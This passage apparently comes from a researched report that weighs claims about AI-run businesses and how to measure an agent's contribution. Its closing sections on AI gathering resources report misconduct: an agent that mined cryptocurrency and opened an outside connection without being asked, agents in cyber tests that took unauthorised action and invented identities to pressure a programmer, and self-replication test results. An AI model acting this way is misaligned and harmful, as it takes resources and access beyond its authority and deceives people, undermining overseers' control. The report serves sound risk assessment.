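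That figure is a forecast of Medvi's sales in 2026, not the value of the company. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* puts Medvi's actual 2025 sales at $401 million. Its founder used AI to write code and handle customer service, but outside partners did some of the other work. With or without AI, a company can keep its own payroll tiny by hiring other companies to do the work.

Moneywise reports that the newspaper's profile left out a warning letter from the US drug regulator, a class action lawsuit and allegations of deepfake images. These don't disprove the sales figures, but they matter to anyone who takes Medvi as proof that AI can replace a company's staff, because staff would normally check advertisements.

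Whether a company has "zero employees" can also depend on who counts as an employee. The software company Swan used the phrase when it reported more than 200 customers, but three founders worked there, according to CTech. The phrase may be legally accurate, but it leaves out the founders' work.

Polsia sells subscriptions, from $29 a month, to AI agents that act as chief executive, engineer and growth manager of a customer's company. It claims a $3.5 million run rate with one founder and no employees. AI Productivity's *Polsia Claims $3.5M Run Rate With One Founder, Zero Employees, All AI* calls the revenue figure unverified. A run rate projects recent revenue over a whole year, so $3.5 million would mean about $290,000 a month.

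Even if the figure is right, it measures what people pay Polsia, not what their AI-run companies earn. Reworked reported that Polsia managed over 1,100 companies when its annual revenue passed $1 million, but Polsia could have grown even if all of those companies were losing money.

An anonymous investigation alleges that people run Polsia by hand and that Polsia can impersonate, halt or delete any customer's company, according to Feedbagel's *Investigation reveals AISLOP's $30M "autonomous AI" company is manually operated*. Neither these allegations nor Polsia's revenue has been verified. Being able to halt an agent would be a sensible safeguard, but it would be harder to justify impersonating a customer's company.

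Felix Craft, an agent set up by the writer Nat Eliason, has a public revenue dashboard. It showed about $78,000 in 30 days, but $41,000 of that came from a $29 guide to hiring an AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Zero-Human Company*. That is roughly 1,400 copies. Many of the buyers presumably wanted to repeat the experiment, so the sales don't show that another agent could earn as much without the publicity.

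By contrast, *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue*, from the anonymous project Auto Company, reports earning nothing. According to the project, its 14 agents completed 781 rounds without human involvement in daily decisions, released more than 13 products and attracted no users. The project has no obvious reason to invent such a failure, though a dramatic one also attracts readers. Like the agents that sold prompts or collected donations online, these agents made things much more easily than they found customers.

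### Two claims that hold up

The better-supported claims are about small teams that use AI rather than companies that AI runs. Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it, in four months. Nolan (2026) reports that it took in nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and that the website company Wix bought it for $80 million by June. Wix had good reason to check the business before spending that much. Base44 is strong evidence of what one founder can do with AI, but Shlomo made the decisions, so it isn't evidence that an AI could have founded the company.

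Fathom AI, which sells software to the medical aesthetics industry, has three people and 12 agents. Fortune (2026) reviewed records showing estimated annual recurring revenue of $300,000 within 12 weeks of launch, from an investment of $300. Fortune summarized this as "$300 in, $300,000 out", which overstates the revenue. An annual rate of $300,000 is $25,000 a month, so the company could have collected only about $70,000 in 12 weeks, even if it had reached that rate on the first day.

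The company's operating costs were under 10% of revenue, or less than $30,000 a year. That wouldn't cover three ordinary salaries, so the costs probably leave out the founders' work. The claim still passes the test because it is modest, the company openly says that three people work there, and an outside publication saw its records.

### "No human decision-maker" and a café that "boomed"

Petersson told Fortune that Andon Labs' businesses have no human "decision-makers". This is roughly right for everyday choices of stock and prices, which people rarely make. But people made some larger decisions, such as choosing the San Francisco premises, and Luna dismissed a worker only after people at Andon Labs prompted it.

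At the same Fortune conference, in June 2026, Petersson warned established firms about competitors that "basically have no humans in them at all". His own shops don't fit that description, since they employ shop workers and baristas. He was more careful about how soon AI could take over other industries. Lichtenberg reports that he estimated zero years for vending machines, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care, and said that AI does best in simple operations.

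PYMNTS's headline about the Stockholm café, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), is more misleading. The article says the café "earned" 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, but that was revenue, not profit.

Some of the money came from unusual deals that Mona negotiated. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. If both payments fell within the two weeks, they made up 27% of revenue. These were good ideas, but neither shows steady demand for coffee, and the café still had to cover the cost of making the 300 cups.

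Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders. It placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery, a third of what the pastry deal brought in. By November the café had few customers.

Andon Labs owns the café and bears its losses, although PYMNTS also wrote that Mona "owned financial outcomes from day one". The table lists the answers to the five questions for the main cases, with the last question in the final column.

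| Case | What the AI decided | What it could do without approval | Who could stop it and who bore the losses | Best outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z at launch | How much to trust people's tips, according to the plan | No trades | Walters could stop it; token holders lost money | Blockchain records and press reports |
| Virtuals' Luna | Trades and rewards | Token transfers | Virtuals, probably; token holders bear price falls | Blockchain records |
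| Nate, as alleged | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Saniger controlled it; investors lost money | Internal messages in court papers |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Less than advertised | Not part of the claim | The firms; clients bear investment losses | SEC findings |
| Medvi, Swan, Base44 and Fathom AI | Parts of the work | Tasks the founders delegated | The founders and any investors | Strongest for Base44 and Fathom AI |
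| Polsia | Customers' plans and daily tasks, by its own account | Code, emails and posts, by its own account | Allegedly Polsia; customers risk their fees | None for its revenue claim |
| Felix Craft | How to earn money from $1,000 | Unclear | Eliason, presumably | A public dashboard |
| Auto Company | Products and prices | Releasing products | Its anonymous operators | None |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | Stock, prices and hiring | Most routine orders and messages | Andon Labs | News reports |

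### Why promoters exaggerate, and when they do the opposite

According to the SEC, Nate's investors put in over $42 million for an app that was supposed to need no human workers. An app that relied on a call centre would have been worth far less, because its costs would have risen with every order. Token sellers have a more direct incentive to make such claims, because attention can raise a token's price. One burst of attention from Andreessen helped make ai16z's tokens worth almost a hundred times the fund's assets.

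Companies that sell AI also benefit when others make the claim. Altman's company sells the kind of model such businesses use, and the New York Times profile of Medvi mentioned an email in which he said he had won a bet about when a one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Andon Labs gets publicity for its research and for Pion from every article about a shop without a human boss.

Legal liability, however, discourages people from claiming that an AI runs a fund. Protos points out that anyone who manages other people's money in the United States may need a licence and has to keep records and disclose risks. Daos.fun therefore had good reason not to claim that AI agents owned or controlled the funds on its site, and it made no such claim. One of those funds said only that it "may or may not use AI to help make calculated bets".

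A company can also advertise its AI while refusing responsibility for what the AI produces. Medvi warned on its website that the site might contain AI-generated text and images, and did not guarantee their accuracy (Buntz, 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*). Andon Labs emphasises human control when it discusses its workers' pay and legal protection, and AI control when it discusses who runs the shop. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only one will misjudge how independent the agent is.

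Companies tend to exaggerate their AI's independence in advertising and play it down in their legal terms, so it helps to compare the two. An agent can probably spend a customer's money without asking if the company acknowledges this even in its terms.

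## How to tell the AI's contribution from the people's

Even if an AI really did choose a shop's stock and prices, that doesn't tell us how much difference it made. An agent's contribution is the result it got minus the result a stated alternative manager would have got with the same money, site, staff and customers:

contribution = result with the agent − result with the alternative manager

Nobody can observe both results in the same shop in the same month, and the missing one is easy to forget. Petersson recounts that Andon Labs asked the agent running its Stockholm café to justify the opening hours. The café had never been open outside those hours, but the agent analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing at other times.

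### Compared with whom?

How much an AI seems to have contributed can depend entirely on what it is compared with. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on running a simulated shop that sells goods to businesses in other countries. Each run started with $80,000 and lasted 30 simulated days. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final net worth of $188,488 over ten runs.

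| Alternative manager | Alternative's result | Gemini's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The best hand-written program | $436,195 | −$247,707 |
| A program that aims for fast sales | about $127,000 | about +$61,000 |
| Nobody, with the shop idle and paying $200 a day in overheads | $74,000 | +$114,488 |
| The weakest model, MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | +$167,632 |

All four contributions are correct, so a claim about what an AI added means little unless it names the alternative the AI is compared with. For an owner, the sensible alternative is a person they could have hired or a program they could have installed. The best program used only information that the agents could also see, but it may not qualify, because Pan and colleagues designed both the program and the simulator, and an ordinary owner has nobody with that knowledge.

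Contributions also don't add up to 100%. If a café sells $500 of coffee a day with a manager and a barista, and nothing when either is missing, each contributes the full $500. A claim such as "the AI did 70% of the work" therefore needs a further rule for dividing the credit.

### Putting someone else in charge

The most direct method is to give the same business to a person, a simple rule or another model and compare the results. Researchers get human and rule-based baselines this way in simulations, where they can restart the same market for each manager, but they can't restart a real business.

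In his 2026 talk, Petersson said that Andon Labs had replaced the AI manager of its café, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about a month earlier. He said Gemini had lost 6,000 in a few months, but didn't name the currency. GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better, though he acknowledged that the two were hard to compare. Gemini was in charge when newspaper coverage was bringing in curious customers, which should have helped its results, but it also had to get a new business started, which should have hurt them, so it is unclear which model the comparison favors.

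The two models behaved differently. Gemini agreed when a customer asked for a 99% discount. GPT was harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Such caution saves money on discounts but may lose income that cheap advertising would have brought in. To estimate the overall effect, Andon Labs would need to know how often each kind of request came up and how much the advertising would have earned.

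### Removing one part at a time

Another method keeps the agent but removes one part of its set-up, such as a tool or a second agent, while everything else stays the same. The two phases of Project Vend can't be compared this way, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and Claudius's AI colleagues between them.

Anthropic didn't train a model specifically as a shopkeeper or add new defences against manipulation, so neither can explain the better results. Other things did change, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic thinks compulsory price checks helped a lot and the AI chief executive didn't. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, though an informed one, since its staff watched the shop every day.

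An invented example with only two changes shows why the division is hard. The table gives a shop's weekly profit.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | $10 |
| New model | $0 | $100 |

Together, the new model and the new instructions raise profit by $150. Removing only the new model lowers profit by $90, and removing only the new instructions lowers it by $100. These losses add up to $190, more than the $150 gain, because each change works better with the other and both losses include that shared benefit.

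One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that takes every order in which the owner could have made the changes and averages what each change adds. The new model adds $50 if it comes first and $90 if it comes second, so its share is $70. The new instructions add $60 if they come first and $100 if they come second, so their share is $80. Those shares add up to $150, but calculating them requires a result for every combination of changes.

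Testing every combination of Project Vend's four main changes would take 16 trials. At four weeks each, one shop would need 64 weeks, and its customers' behaviour would change in that time. Testing the full set-up and four versions that each leave out one change would take 20 weeks. Anthropic would learn which changes were worth keeping, but not how to divide the credit among them.

Removing a part also requires deciding what to put in its place. Pan and colleagues ran a competent hand-written program in their simulator and then replaced only its pricing. The full program finished with $144,069. It finished with $93,806 when it charged extremely high prices, and with $35,697 when it priced goods close to their purchase cost. Good pricing was therefore worth about $50,000 or $108,000, depending on which bad pricing it was compared with.

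### Replaying a recorded decision

Real shops produce realistic situations, but each happens only once. To try to get around this, Andon Labs copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment and continues from there in a simulation, where it can test different models on the same situation many times. Petersson says that starting from real history makes the agents much less likely to suspect a test, especially in the first few turns.

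A listener asked Gemini, which was running one of Andon Labs' radio stations, for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. Andon Labs then replayed the situation 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but a model that would play it one time in ten still has a 7% chance of not playing it in 25 replays.

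The lab also replayed Luna's decision to dismiss a worker at Andon Market. It reports that most of the seven models it tried agreed with Luna, so the choice of model seems to have made little difference to the decision itself. The main difference from a human manager was probably the delay.

A replay could measure that delay only if it started before Andon Labs asked Luna to review the worker. It could start on the day of the third late arrival, when Luna's handbook called for a formal warning. Only half the copies would get a reminder. Andon Labs could then count how many late shifts passed before each model acted, and compare the two groups to measure the reminder's effect.

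Replays become less reliable the longer they continue, because simulated workers and customers have to supply the replies. A replay can show that another model would have dismissed the worker, but not whether the real shop would have sold more afterwards.

In a simulated business, researchers can replay a run from a saved point through to the end. Business Arena saves the market, the agent's files and the text in the model's context window, so they can try several continuations from the same point. Pan and colleagues used this to run six copies of a Qwen model in parallel, repeatedly keeping the two that were doing best and making three copies of each. When they chose every five days, the business finished with $108,878. When they chose every day, it finished with $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs.

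They conclude that a day is too short to judge a business decision, because stock takes time to arrive and sell. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Qwen's ordinary runs had a standard deviation of about $51,000, so chance could easily produce a gap of $16,000.

### Putting a value on interventions

A log of interventions shows when people helped. Estimating the agent's contribution also requires working out what would have happened without that help.

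For example, an agent offers 20 hoodies at $10 each, although they cost the shop $30 each. If nobody intervenes, all 20 sell and the shop loses $400. Instead, a worker raises the price to $45, and 12 sell for a total profit of $180. The shop's accounts show only that profit, but the worker's correction was worth $580, the difference between the $180 profit and the $400 loss the agent would have made alone.

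A person should keep the log of human help, because an agent that overlooks a problem may also overlook the person who fixes it. Luna's records, for example, left out most of one worker's late arrivals. Even a careful human record will miss some help. A customer may decide not to exploit a pricing error because an employee is watching, and nobody will write that down.

Charging the agent for help puts part of the cost into the accounts. Andon Labs already charges its vending agents a fee when people order or restock for them. It could charge for corrections too, but a fee based on time would still undervalue them. The worker who changed the hoodie price, for example, might have spent two minutes on it. Copying the shop just before a correction and running the copy without it would give a better estimate of the correction's value, at least over the next few days.

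### Tracing money to single actions

Business Arena can also trace each gain or loss to the actions that produced it. The simulator records every purchase, price change, delivery charge and sale. From a completed order, the software finds the price the agent set, the supplier it chose and the information it had looked up.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the cost of delivering a product to Brazil, set a price that covered it, and earned a margin of 31.5%. In the same run, it underestimated the cost of delivering another product and had a margin of −37%, spending $137 for every $100 of sales. The run's final balance would not have shown the difference between these two decisions.

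This method needs complete records, which few real shops have, and it doesn't compare the action with an alternative. Pan and colleagues describe how two models responded to the same rise in tariffs. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate and adjusted its prices, and the order traced to that decision earned $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 didn't look up the rate, and its order lost $34.15. The orders may also have differed in size or product, so the gap of about $2,171 may not be the value of checking the rate.

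Comparing whole runs is a better way to answer that question. In ten simulated markets, a program that accounted for freight and tariffs finished with an average of $99,899, while one that ignored tariffs averaged $70,267. Accounting for these costs therefore added almost $30,000 to the program's average result.

Tracing also misses sales that never happened. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something at Andon Market, according to The Next Web. Luna was offline, and the worker in the shop had no authority to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails for about two weeks, and their mugs arrived broken. Most customers would presumably have left without buying anything, and the accounts would not show the lost sales.

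### What Andon Market really cost

A full-cost account adds up the cost of everything a business used, whoever paid for it. Etailment reported that after five months, Andon Market had made about $20,000 in sales and used about $20,000 worth of inference, while its budget had fallen by nearly $40,000. That fall isn't necessarily the same as the shop's loss.

Whether that is right depends on what the budget pays for, and the published accounts differ. Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods "covers our rent, operating costs, and hopefully profit". But Luna also said that it owned the shop, which it doesn't. bzh.life, relaying Bloomberg, lists the lease separately from the $100,000 and reports that people at Andon Labs arrange the workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift.

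Even if the sales revenue went back into the account, Luna spent only about $60,000 from it, not enough to cover the rent plus the wages of one worker at a time. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. At 40 hours a week each and an average of $23 an hour, their wages come to about $39,900, which would bring rent and wages to $77,400.

One of the workers told Pirate Wires that he worked part-time, so the true cost may be somewhere between the two. Either way, Andon Labs must have paid at least some of the rent or wages separately, and it probably paid both.

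| Five months at Andon Market | Two full-time workers | One worker at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 | −$37,500 |
| Wages | −$39,900 | −$26,700 |
| Inference | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Result before stock and set-up | −$77,400 | −$64,200 |
| Stock and set-up, if the budget paid for nothing else | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Result | −$137,400 | −$124,200 |

The shop's loss was therefore at least $64,000 and may have been more than $130,000, compared with $40,000 based on the budget. If the sales revenue went into a different account, Luna spent only $40,000 from the budget, and the loss was $20,000 smaller. Counting unsold stock would reduce the loss a little, while counting payroll taxes and the time of Andon Labs' own staff would increase it.

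Luna's contribution can be measured without counting rent and shop workers' wages, because a human manager would have had to pay them too. If the goods cost half their selling price, Luna earned $10,000 of gross profit and used $20,000 of inference, a loss of $10,000 before rent and wages. A human manager on $6,000 a month would have cost $30,000 over the same period, and would have needed $20,000 of gross profit, or $40,000 in sales, to do as well as Luna. On these assumptions, Luna was the better choice unless a person could have doubled its sales.

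But Luna also had a human liaison at Andon Labs, Leah Stamm, according to News Anyway. If supervising Luna took ten hours a week at $50 an hour, it cost another $10,800. A human manager who needed no such supervision could then have matched Luna's financial result with sales of about $18,300, less than Luna achieved. If that manager had sold as much as Luna, the manager would have produced the better financial result once Luna's supervision took more than about nine hours a week.

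### A trial that could settle it

A convincing trial would compare many similar shops and assign their managers at random. With only one AI-run shop and one ordinary shop, a better street or a friendlier worker could explain the difference. One shop per model would also be too few, because results vary even when the same model runs the shop. In Business Arena, where every run had the same simulated market, 35% of the variation in results was between runs of the same model.

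The number of shops a trial needs depends on how much their profits vary. If the standard deviation of monthly profit between shops is $3,000, the trial would need about 37 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $2,000 a month. If each shop instead had both kinds of manager in turn, in random order, and the difference in monthly profit between the two periods had a standard deviation of $1,500, about seven shops in total would be enough.

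Agents and people could be compared by having them run vending machines, which would cost less than leasing shops. Andon Labs had seven machines by August 2025. Each could spend six months under an agent and six under a person, with the same starting stock and cash each time. Both managers would work remotely and write to customers and staff by text, so that nobody knew which was in charge. The staff would have to agree to this beforehand. Working remotely might put the person at a disadvantage, so a few machines could also have a human manager on site for comparison.

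The model, tools and instructions would have to stay fixed throughout the trial. Andon Labs normally changes them. Petersson told KTVU that the company would switch models as new ones came out and "try to always use the best model available". That makes sense for a shop that wants to make money, but a trial that allowed it would measure the engineers' ongoing improvements as well as the agent, and the human manager should then get as much support.

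The trial would also have to continue after the novelty wears off, since novelty brought curious visitors to Andon Market. Hiding the manager's identity would help, but regular customers might guess it. The organisers could run the machines for several months before counting results, and exclude the first month after each change of manager.

Before a trial starts, its organizers should publish how they will measure success, preferably as profit after all costs, including inference and supervision. They should also list the few situations in which people may step in, such as illegal sales or danger to staff. If people corrected every bad price the agent set, the results would reflect their judgment as well as the agent's. The final report should include every machine, even those that went bankrupt, because leaving out the failures would make an unreliable agent look like a good manager.

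## What the failures show about AI gathering resources on its own

Safety researchers want to know whether an AI could build up money and computing power without help. Andon Labs wants the public and policymakers to know how far AIs can do this by running businesses, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. An AI would have to get starting money, keep control of it, earn more than its running costs, reinvest the surplus, and keep going even if its operator stopped cooperating.

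### How far agents have got

People supplied the starting money in almost every trial, including the $100,000 budget for Luna's shop. Agents can sometimes get a little money from strangers. In September 2026, an AI agent emailed a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looking for paid freelance work to cover its token costs. His post about the email drew more than a million views. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes seeing the post, getting in touch and paying $8 for an article. He was curious about the agent, so his payment is weak evidence that ordinary customers would pay.

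Keeping the money is harder. A program can open a cryptocurrency wallet without proof of identity, but Freysa and aixbt, two AI personas that could spend from their wallets, both lost money to strangers. Truth Terminal, whose creator held the keys, kept its fortune longer. Banks, unlike cryptocurrency wallets, ask for a legal identity. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes Tally, an agent that operated a small online business but needed a person to set up its accounts and hand over a prepaid card. None of these cases shows an agent keeping a large sum safe for months without a person in charge of the account.

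In simulations, agents easily earn more than they cost to run. GPT-6 Astra's gain in Vending-Bench 2, for example, was more than 18 times its inference cost. Agents running real businesses have done much worse. Anthropic's office shop made a profit in most weeks by late 2025, though perhaps not after paying for labour and the model. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them. All 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total, though new businesses often start with losses.

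Starting with an existing business may not help an agent much either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour test in which an agent got a working phone app, $350 and its own computer. The agent improved the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the balance fell to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which may include the cost of running the model.

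Reinvestment works in simulations. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money about 14 times on average, which it could do only by putting its earnings back into stock. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, a real system that he said would go further. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays its own running costs, stops if the wallet is empty, and uses any profit to fund a copy of itself. Pplware reports no earnings, so Automaton so far shows only that someone can build such a system.

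No agent has clearly kept running without a cooperative operator. In November 2026 a developer known as Vechen told several models that their owner had died and they needed nobody's permission, according to OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*. He claims that one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and its subscription's end date, opened a wallet and sent about 40 sub-agents to earn money. They won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours.

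That is $4 a day for 40 agents, which would hardly pay for their tokens. We also have only Vechen's word for the claim. His own software lets an agent schedule its work and change its code. He says he later cut off the agent's internet and cloud access, but it is unclear from his wording whether this stopped it.

Most agents also depend on a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs their model and could cut them off at any time. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this objection to Wen's talk of "sovereign" AIs, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* An agent built on a model that anyone can download would avoid that problem, but it would still need somebody's computers.

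### The break-even condition

An agent can support itself only if:

gross profit per day > inference cost per day + other costs per day

Dividing by the number of tokens it uses gives the highest price it can afford:

highest price per million tokens = (gross profit per day − other costs per day) ÷ millions of tokens used per day

Suppose an agent sells posters online. Each day it makes $12 in gross profit, pays $2 for its website and uses 5 million tokens. It breaks even if the model costs $2 per million tokens. All the figures in this table are invented.

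| Situation | Gross profit per copy | Inference per copy | Other costs per copy | Total daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, $3 per million tokens | $12 | $15 | $2 | −$5 |
| One copy, $1 per million tokens | $12 | $5 | $2 | +$5 |
| 100 copies at $3, each with its own customers | $12 | $15 | $2 | −$500 |
| 100 copies at $1, each with its own customers | $12 | $5 | $2 | +$500 |
| 100 copies at $1, competing for the same customers | $4 | $5 | $2 | −$300 |

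A lower model price can turn an agent's loss into a profit. Copying the agent multiplies its profit or loss, but copies that sell the same posters to the same people reduce one another's profits. Cheaper models also help every other seller who uses them, so gross profit may fall along with inference costs.

The results for this condition differ widely between the simulated and real businesses. In Backlund and Petersson's original simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained $1,718 on average. At 25 million tokens a run, that would have covered its inference costs at any price below about $69 per million tokens. The agent that ran the phone app processed 320.7 million input tokens in a day and earned nothing, so it could not have covered its inference costs at any price above zero.

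Sales at Andon Market, Luna's shop, didn't cover the rent, so it would have lost money even if the model had been free. Falling model prices matter much more to a software-only business.

### Which failures are likely to last

Failures of memory and attention will probably fade first. In early 2025, a late delivery could lead a model to close its business, but the best models now keep working through a full simulated year. Software that records every order prevents other mistakes. However, agents running real businesses still lost track of orders in 2026.

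The agents' eagerness to please comes from their training. Andon Labs wrote in 2025 that it was often obvious that developers had trained the models behind its agents to be helpful chatbots rather than to run a business. One agent set up a board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Anthropic suggested training future models by rewarding sound business decisions.

Developers choose what to reward, so they could remove this weakness quickly. But later Claude models refused to give refunds in simulations, which suggests that a worse weakness can replace it. Developers can also reverse their decisions, as Anthropic did when it dropped part of a model's business training. How long the weakness lasts therefore depends on both what developers want and what they can do.

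Better models won't remove the need for a legal identity, a bank account and physical work. Wen argues that agents now lack permission to act in the world rather than intelligence, which is a reasonable view of these tasks. Laws and banking rules tend to change slowly, but one willing person can sign the lease, open the account and stack the shelves. A criminal could secretly do for an AI what Andon Labs does openly. These barriers would therefore hold back an AI acting alone much more than one with a human partner.

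A lack of customers, one of the most common recent failures, has several causes. Tally sold a $39 guide to setting up an agent like itself and needed 257 sales to reach its $10,000 target. It had none by the second day. Its log has an entry about another AI-run business that sold similar products and had earned nothing in about 200 days. A better model might choose a better product, but it would still face established competitors, customers who don't know it, and rules against spam, which Tally's own instructions also forbid.

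### Tests of self-replication

To keep running after its operator stopped supporting it, an AI would need to run copies of itself on computers the operator doesn't control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, includes tests of the skills this would take. Models try to obtain a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), get computing power, copy a model onto the new machines and keep access to them. Some tasks involve passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company.

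The institute gives results for 11 of its 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them.

The tests are simplified and check whether a model can complete a single task, so their results can differ from the shops' record without contradicting it. Spending money that someone has provided is much easier than earning it from customers. The institute thinks the models it tested would be unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing.

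Suppose an AI needs to complete five steps and has an independent 60% chance of success at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At 90% a step, the chance is 59%, so a moderate improvement at each step could make the AI much more likely to complete all five. Thirty independent attempts at 8% each would also give a 91% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model are likely to fail at the same step for the same reason, and a failed attempt may alert the people trying to stop the next one.

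The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. The institute had "not yet" seen evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

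### An agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked

The clearest report of an AI taking resources without instructions is *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team that trained an agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud servers. The paper says the cloud company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for coins.

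The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining. In another case it had opened a connection to an outside machine, which could have weakened the team's control. Nobody had asked for either action, and the agent's tasks didn't require them. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the alerts came back in several training runs, it compared their times with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible.

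The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, but the evidence it describes doesn't fully support this. If mining didn't help the agent complete its tasks, it isn't clear why rewarding the agent for completing them would have encouraged mining. The agent may have been trying out commands it had learned from text about computers. The team doesn't say how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins, so the episode doesn't show that the agent wanted money or kept any.

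The case does show how an agent could get around the break-even condition by stealing computing power. Suppose mining produces $1 of coins from $5 worth of computing. A business that pays for the computing loses $4, but an agent that steals it gains $1. Here, ordinary security software detected the mining, and the team later trained the model on examples of safe behaviour.

### Whether the failures are reassuring

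The shops' results are somewhat reassuring. Most of the agents lost money even though they had starting capital, friendly operators, people to carry boxes and plenty of free publicity. An AI working against its operator would have none of that help. Andon Labs also looked for signs of power-seeking in its vending agents in 2025. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as any business might, but didn't collect sensitive information from customers or resist being shut down.

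Most agents that traded, built apps or sold guides online did badly, as the shops did. Shops may be a poor way for software to make money, since a program has no advantage with rent, wages or lifting boxes, but that probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Freelance work might suit agents better, since companies already pay for programming by AI. But a customer can usually rent the same model directly, so a self-employed agent would have to offer something the model alone doesn't.

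A more worrying reply is that an AI could commit theft or fraud without running a shop. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in 2026, and that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. One agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer, who refused to give in. Nobody had asked the agents to make money, but a swindler could use the same kind of deception.

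Stealing brings difficulties that selling doesn't. Victims complain, banks freeze accounts, and companies fix the weakness that the thief used. Shopkeeping trials don't test whether an AI can avoid detection or move stolen money, so Luna's surplus of candles is almost no evidence about whether an AI could support itself by fraud.

Some people also worry that agents will earn more as they become more ruthless, and refusing refunds and lying to suppliers did save some models money in simulations, where nobody could sue them. But the worst-behaved models usually lost the contests in Vending-Bench Arena, so capable agents don't seem to need dishonesty, even if it may help them.

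An agent might also take advantage of people without breaking any rule. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a small marketplace in which Claude agents negotiated 186 real deals, worth $4,000 in all, for 69 employees. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that some agents did clearly better than others across the marketplace's four parallel versions, and that the people involved couldn't tell. This suggests that people who deal with a better negotiator may not realise what they are losing. It doesn't show that an agent could build up a business, because the agents were selling goods that people already owned.

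The failures are fairly good evidence that the agents in these trials couldn't support themselves by honest trade, but much weaker evidence about later agents. The best balance in Vending-Bench 2 roughly tripled in a year. If results in real shops improve even partly in line with the simulation, the failures won't be reassuring for long.

### Why income would not be enough for decisive power

An AI would have decisive power if it could get its way even when governments and everyone else opposed it. Running a profitable business falls far short of that. The invented poster seller from earlier makes $5 a day. If setting up another copy cost $500, each copy could pay for a new one every 100 days, so the number of copies would double in that time. Assuming demand for posters never ran out, there would be about 1,000 copies after 1,000 days, together earning around $5,000 a day, or less than $2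 million a year.

Many people and companies far richer than that still have to obey the courts. An AI with money can buy only what others are willing and allowed to sell. A bank can freeze its account, a cloud company can switch off the machines it runs on, and police can arrest the people who help it. A larger fortune is also harder to hide from them.

Income would matter more if an AI also had other abilities. An AI that could already copy itself and avoid detection could use $5,000 a day to rent more computers or pay people to act for it. Anthropic writes that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". Most of that concern probably comes from the AI's ability to improve itself, since that could make every other step easier.

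AIs could also come to control a lot of money without owning any. Anthropic notes that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, and in some cases only has to compete with a person at a lower cost. If many companies handed their purchasing and hiring to agents, AIs would direct large budgets that legally belonged to people. Owners could still take back control, as Andon Labs can by cancelling Luna's card. That would become harder if no employee remembered how to run the business, and harder still if many companies relied on similar models that went wrong at the same time.
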